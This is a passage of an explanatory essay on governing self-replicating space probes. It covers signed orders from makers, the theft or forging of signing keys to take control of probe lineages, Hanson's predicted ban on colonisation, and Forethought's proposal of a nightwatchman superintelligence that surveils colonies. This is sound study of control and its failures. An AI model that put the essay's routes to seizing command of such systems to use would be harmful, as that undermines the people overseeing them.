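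The lasting value of a head start depends on how well settlements can be defended. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would need, since invaders must bring everything across interstellar space. The first settlers could then hold their star indefinitely. Long-range weapons might destroy a settlement, but would probably not let the attacker take its resources. Long after the frontier has passed, a region would belong mainly to the descendants of those who reached it first and left settlers behind. Leaving settlers behind is only a slight disadvantage in competition at the frontier, because it takes a tiny share of the resources.

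Under these conditions, a fixed lineage could be overtaken and still keep every star it had settled. In the example of a rival that builds 20 years faster, the fixed lineage would keep a region about 2,500 light years in radius, or roughly 1/400 of the area of the galaxy's disc. It might also gain stars that faster colonists had passed over. Hanson's earlier paper allows for slower waves that use what the first wave leaves behind, though he warns that he has not studied them much.

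Strong defence would also keep the originals from dying out in competition with mutants. If the originals in the model by Chen and colleagues could repel every attack, β and δ would both be zero. With the other values unchanged, the originals would grow at a rate of 0.99 and the mutants at 0.75, plus a small number added by new mutations. The population would settle at about one mutant for every 24 originals.

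Hanson's assumption, which he bases on the resources that travel requires, is weakest against a rival that learns. If every fixed settlement has the same defences, an attacker that finds a weakness at one star can use it at all the others. Even if one settlement discovers a remedy, later ones can't inherit it. The makers could store 20 different defence systems and have each factory choose one at random, so that a single discovery would expose only about 5% of the stars. This would slow the attacker, but an adaptable rival could eventually find a weakness in each of the 20 systems, and the fixed lineage couldn't add another.

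## Changing the instructions from outside

A lineage of probes with fixed instructions that had run out of defences could add another if its makers could send one. This is a middle course, in which a probe cannot rewrite its own instructions but accepts changes from an authorised sender. Unlike a machine under broadcast control, the probe carries complete instructions and keeps working when no message comes.

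### How a probe could recognise an order

Anyone with a strong transmitter could send orders to a probe, so the probe must be able to verify that orders come from its makers. With digital signatures, the makers sign each order with a private key that only they hold, and the probe checks the signature with a public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an enemy who takes a probe apart finds nothing that would help to forge an order.

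One of the simplest schemes, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, relies on a one-way function f, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the makers want to decide later whether probes may mine moons covered in growing films:

1. Before launch, they choose two long random numbers, a for "mine" and b for "spare", and keep both secret.
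2. They store f(a) and f(b) in the probe's read-only memory.
3. Centuries later, they decide to spare the films and broadcast b.
4. The probe computes f(b), finds that it matches the stored value for "spare", and obeys.

To sign a longer order, the makers compute a 256-bit summary of it and sign each bit of the summary in this way. Changing one word of the order changes the summary, so the signature no longer matches. Each set of secret numbers can safely sign only one order, because the broadcast reveals half the numbers. But Ralph Merkle found a way to check many sets against one stored number. With 20 levels, his scheme needs only 256 bits of read-only memory to check about a million orders, or one every ten years for ten million years.

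A probe receives these orders after its parent has written its read-only memory, so it must keep them in memory that can change. A complete reset would erase them, and an offspring with blank mutable state would start without them. The parent can pass them on, and the offspring can check each signature against its own copy of the public key, so a parent that had drifted could not alter an order undetected. It could still withhold one. If the makers number their orders, the offspring can notice a gap in the series, but it can't tell that the latest order is missing until a later one arrives.

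### Late, forged and unwelcome orders

An order travels at the speed of light, so it will eventually catch any frontier of slower probes, at least within a galaxy. If the frontier advances at a fraction β of light speed and the makers send an order T years after launch, the order catches up T/(1 − β) years after launch. The table gives the results for an order sent 1,000 years after launch.

| Speed of the frontier, as a fraction of light speed | Years from launch until the order arrives | Distance from home, in light years |
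|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (Tipler's example) | 1,026 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.999 | 1 million | 999,000 |

The probes follow their old instructions until a new order reaches them. If the order has to travel billions of light years, the expansion of the universe can prevent it from ever arriving.

A thief who stole the private key could order the probes to obey a new key that only the thief held. If the makers noticed after three years and broadcast a cancellation, it would reach every star three years after the thief's order, because both messages travel at the speed of light. The makers could prevent the takeover by designing the probes to wait 100 years before carrying out any order, and to drop the order if a cancellation arrives in the meantime. The thief could then cancel genuine orders too, but the probes would continue under the instructions they already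 had.

Requiring several keys also reduces the risk from theft. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen per century, and the makers replace all the keys every century, a thief who needs three out of five has about a 9% chance of success over a million years. If the thief needs five out of nine, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,000. These figures assume that thefts are independent. Keys can also get lost, and if the holders lose five of the nine, nobody can send an order and the lineage's design is fixed from then on.

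Someone who learned to reverse the one-way function could do more damage than a thief, because they could calculate the private key from the public key in any captured probe. An attacker near the frontier could then command nearby probes tens of thousands of years before a warning arrived from home. Somebody might find a mathematical shortcut in a million years of trying. Guessing would almost certainly fail, since a computer that tried 10³⁰ numbers a second for ten billion years would have about 3 chances in 10³⁰ of finding a 256-bit secret. The makers could require signatures under two or three unrelated schemes, so that a single discovery would not be enough to forge a command.

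A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed the order. If the makers' descendants come to want something quite different, the probes will still accept their orders, even though the probes' existing instructions may be closer to the original goals. One safeguard is to let orders add prohibitions but never remove them. The makers could then protect life in methane lakes when they learned of it, and no later government could lift the ban on mining worlds with water.

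This safeguard has its own drawback, because prohibitions accumulate. Suppose each probe builds two copies, and each copy has a 0.8 chance of success. If every order put 1% of the remaining sites off limits, the lineage would stop growing after 47 orders. No one could repeal a mistaken prohibition, either.

### Orders that follow the frontier

Shulman's plan for probes that spread first and produce welfare later allowed for outside control. The final directive could either state what the probes should produce or require them to obey further orders travelling behind the frontier.

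The second option gives the makers a long time to think. In Tipler's example, the probes take 4 million years to cross the galaxy while light takes 100,000 years, so the makers could wait 3.9 million years and their order would still reach the far side with the first probes. Even if the probes flew 10 billion light years at 99.9% of the speed of light, the makers would have about 10 million years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. A signed order is also much easier to detect than "the most distant accessible galaxies", which removes one of Landry's objections to the plan.

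But the key becomes more valuable as the lineage grows. On launch day it controls one probe, and by the time the order is due it controls billions of stars. The makers would have to guard it for millions of years against people with a growing motive to steal it or take over the government that holds it.

### Hanson's prediction of a ban

A government that could not rely on its orders being followed might prefer to let nobody leave. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a central government will ban interstellar colonisation or control it tightly, for fear of what independent colonies might become. He observes that human organisations have kept growing in size and scope, and that few people want to reverse this. Futurists in particular want strong governance to deal with competition, overpopulation and descendants whose values drift. Within a few centuries, a world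 government might manage all these problems.

Independent colonies could undo the central government's work. They could let their populations grow very rapidly, allow their values to drift, or outcompete industries at home. They would also lower the status of the people who run the central government. Yet tight control is hard at such distances, because colonists could not wait for central approval of every decision, and including them in government as equals would slow it down enormously. One lasting failure, in which some colony's descendants begin to expand aggressively, could cancel every success elsewhere. This danger grows with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology, so the rulers may forbid settlement beyond some manageable limit.

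Hanson accepts that a ban would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expansive one, but he thinks rulers may give little weight to a meeting that is perhaps a billion years away. The only civilisations he suggests may have kept a ban are those of the aliens who might be behind some UFO sightings, which is very weak evidence that a ban can last. Like control, a ban fails if a single group escapes. If the chance of any group escaping were one in a million each year, the ban would last a million years on average, no longer than a slow expansion might take.

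A reader of Hanson's essay asked why a governor and garrison should keep obeying an authority 25 light years away when help could not reach them in time. The makers would need a ban less if they could send a governor that could not change sides.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, proposes a governor of this kind in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). The governor would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than any human. The name "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does nothing except enforce contracts, protect property and defend its citizens.

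The idea appears in passing in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends how the world should handle superintelligent AI. The supplement proposes distributing claims to resources in space, and suggests that every colonising probe carry a nightwatchman to stop the colony from sending out probes to seize resources claimed by others. Forethought gives the nightwatchman wider duties. Others had similar ideas earlier, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were working on one in 2022.

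Forethought's argument begins with delay. On Earth, a government can punish a crime soon after it happens, and empires have held together when messages took up to about three months. If an aggressor conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to somebody else. Even if every star system could defend itself, a single rogue system could still do three kinds of harm:

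- It could race for unclaimed resources and waste much of them on speed, as in Hanson's analysis of the frontier.
- It might set off a catastrophe that destroys everything within reach. The usual example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all the matter in its path. Nobody knows whether it is possible to trigger one.
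- It could create suffering on an astronomical scale, which its neighbours would be unable to stop.

With enough star systems slowly drifting away from their parent civilisations, Forethought considers such failures a statistical inevitability, except for any that physics rules out. Prevention therefore has to be local and come before the act. The proposal works as follows:

1. Nobody launches until people have reflected on the nightwatchman's design and rules, and preferably not until technology is nearly mature and they know which dangers it must guard against.
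2. Every probe that leaves the Solar System carries a nightwatchman. A very slow probe, or one unable to replicate, might be exempt.
3. At the destination, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else. It watches the growth of industry and ensures that any new ASI either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
4. It lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, or in breach of the rules against racing.
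5. It enforces a narrow universal code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. To do so, it or a trusted delegate audits how the colony uses computers and other resources.
6. It accepts changes to its policy from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote to add a prohibition or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant parties and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. Suppose someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to run certain programs for the other. Neither can see what the other's computers are doing, and news of cheating would take more than two million years to arrive, but a nightwatchman at each end could check that the programs were being run.

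The guards have to leave with the first dangerous probes, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a guard that came later. Finnveden and colleagues had already listed unauthorised space travel among the few things a dominant institution would have to prevent, since anyone who escaped could build a rival civilisation. They thought preventing it would matter less once the institution had sent out its own wave of colonisation and controlled all accessible resources.

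This scheme holds much less constant than a fixed design does. The colonists and their machines may learn, redesign themselves and change their goals, and the nightwatchman intervenes only to prevent the worst results. A lineage could lose its original mission entirely without breaking the code. Because the scheme leaves most of the lineage's adaptability intact, it may be the better choice for makers who mainly fear runaway replicators.

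It also makes value drift a problem for the nightwatchman itself. To stay ahead of a population that keeps learning, the nightwatchman must either learn too or hold the population back. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution in this position might have to forbid any AI better than its own. The nightwatchman must also apply words such as "suffering" to beings that nobody imagined before launch. The *AI 2040* supplement concedes that advanced AI might need considerable reflection to work out exactly what counts as torture. Forethought hopes for near-perfect reliability from backups, error correction and formally verified software. As with a probe's core instructions, these measures protect the wording of the code more than its interpretation.

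The guards must be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and all of the future, to be far below one. With one guard in each of a thousand trillion star systems, even an expected total of 0.1 failures would require each guard to have no more than a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of ever failing.

### Forethought's objections to its own plan

The proposal is itself a lock-in event. A code that is too broad and too hard to update may block moral and social progress, but rogue actors will get around one that is too narrow and change one that is too easy to update. Forethought leaves open who should vote on changes and how, and notes that distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive messages from the centre. It expects few updates to be necessary, because scientists will probably have learned which catastrophes are possible before anyone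 leaves. That may be true of physical dangers, but it is less likely to be true of moral discoveries, which could come at any time.

Identical guards would share any bug, and each would have overwhelming power over its star system. Forethought suggests building the guards in very different ways to enforce the same policy. But more designs mean a greater chance that at least one is flawed, and one unguarded system might be enough to destroy the rest. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs was flawed would be about 10%.

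| Arrangement | Chance that some systems have no working guard | Chance that none has a working guard |
|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, one on each probe | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Three designs on every probe, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Ten designs protect better than one against harms that stay local, such as suffering in one star system, but worse against vacuum decay, which a single failure could cause. Putting three guards on every probe improves on the single design against both kinds of harm, if two sound guards can restrain a flawed third. The benefit would be smaller if the designs shared mistakes.

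Surveillance is another drawback. The guard would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or disable the guard itself, and might need to watch every large industrial facility in the system. Forethought would limit enforcement to the gravest harms and tolerate some tax evasion. It also suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, travel will be possible only to a few dozen nearby galaxies. A physical catastrophe in one region could then no longer reach the others, but with the guards switched off, nothing in the scheme would prevent suffering.

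Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. One reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* wanted trials first. People's resources could grow tenfold and then tenfold again, with a pause each time to see what went wrong. About seven more tenfold steps would remain before anyone held their full share of the Sun's output. Makers could discover many failures this way while a message could still reach every colony within a few hours. The trials could not reveal failures that take a million years to develop.

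### Whether to fix values at all

Signed orders and nightwatchmen make sense only if the makers know something worth preserving. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, predictably last for a very long time. Some stability may also be necessary to stop worse values from taking over permanently. Even if a society tries to leave every question open, a small, constant chance of settling into a state it cannot leave means that it will almost certainly do so eventually. At 0.1% per century, the probability over a million years is about 99.995%.

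Probe makers choose between read-only and adaptable instructions at launch. Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in if many independent groups send out waves of colonisation and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. By that standard, releasing adaptable probes also locks something in, because nobody can call them back. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* likewise lists widespread space settlement among the events whose effects could last for an extremely long time.

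The case against fixing values is that the makers are probably wrong about something important. *The most important thing we'll ever do* points out that almost every society so far has made serious moral errors, including slavery, the beating of children and the oppression of women. A civilisation that spread through space while pursuing its current aims could copy such errors irreversibly. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, and that committing now to any particular vision would be a great mistake.

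MacAskill supposes, roughly in line with his own views, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future would then be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best possible future's value (20% of 10%). Making the future as good as possible if humanity avoids catastrophe would add 72% (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much. A lineage of probes that copied its instructions perfectly could keep the future at 10% of its possible value for a billion years.

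The dispute depends on how good present values are and on what would replace them. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and fixing today's values would secure a future worth v. If the makers leave values open to reflection, they have a chance p of reaching the best future and otherwise get nothing of value. Leaving values open is then better whenever p is greater than v. With MacAskill's figure of 0.1 for v, p must exceed only 10%, but makers who rated their own values at 0.9 would need it to exceed 90%. If failure meant a future as bad as the best one is good, the threshold for v = 0.1 would rise to 55%.

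Given this result, makers have much more reason to use read-only storage for a prohibition on creating vast suffering than for an instruction to fill the galaxy with one kind of happy life. The prohibition blocks the worst outcomes and does little harm if it is slightly too strict, whereas the instruction commits everything to a single theory of what is good. Even a prohibition can preserve a mistake, though, as the rule about worlds with liquid water would.

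### Fixing only a procedure for revision

Makers could instead fix how values may change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It would need many of the same safeguards as an institution with fixed values, including error correction and checks for drift, but these would protect the procedure rather than any particular result. MacAskill's similar goal, "viatopia", is a state of society that can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be, because existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

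One such procedure is to give rules an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series, recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law naturally expired after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

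Letting a rule expire is more dangerous on a probe than in a parliament, because the probes would start mining living worlds if the rule to spare them lapsed without renewal. Makers should therefore let permissions expire but make prohibitions permanent. For instance, a probe might need a signed renewal every 100,000 years to keep reproducing, and would otherwise stay at its own star. The probes would then stop spreading if their makers died out, which only some makers would want.

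Temporary rules can also become permanent. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of entrenched power turns into a longer one. A government that held the signing key for a century could use it to secure its power for the next thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues describe a more hopeful form of the same process, in which people first stabilise society in other ways, then settle their values over hundreds of years of reflection.

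A vote needs a rule about who can vote. If every probe had one vote, the probes that copied themselves fastest would gain the most votes, and selection would decide the outcome. Readers of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* raised the same problem about people who clone themselves, and one reply suggested treating all the clones as a single entity. For probes with identical minds, this would reduce 10¹¹ votes to one. The makers must also decide whether votes can change the voting procedure itself. A majority could use that power to abolish all later votes, but without it any mistake in the procedure would be permanent. The makers might allow such changes only after two votes a thousand years apart, which would slow a hasty or corrupt majority while still allowing mistakes to be corrected.

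Voting across a galaxy is slow. A central office would need 150,000 years to send a question 50,000 light years, collect the answers and announce the result. Regions could decide for themselves in the meantime, but their rules would diverge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that separated civilisations could carry identical, perfectly preserved algorithms for settling their differences when they meet.

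Makers could also expand in stages. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* reports that the space governance supplement considers distributing 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a millennium. The essay proposes allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and leaving each later shell to a future competition or civic process, so that people can correct mistakes between rounds. Ellery's generation limit could enforce similar stages on a lineage of probes. With steps of five light years, a tail of 200 memory cells would stop the first wave about 1,000 light years from home, and a signed order could then authorise the next. At the speed of Tipler's example, the probes would take 40,000 years to travel that far, while an order would take only 1,000, so the makers could revise both the instructions and the procedure for changing them before the second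 wave left.
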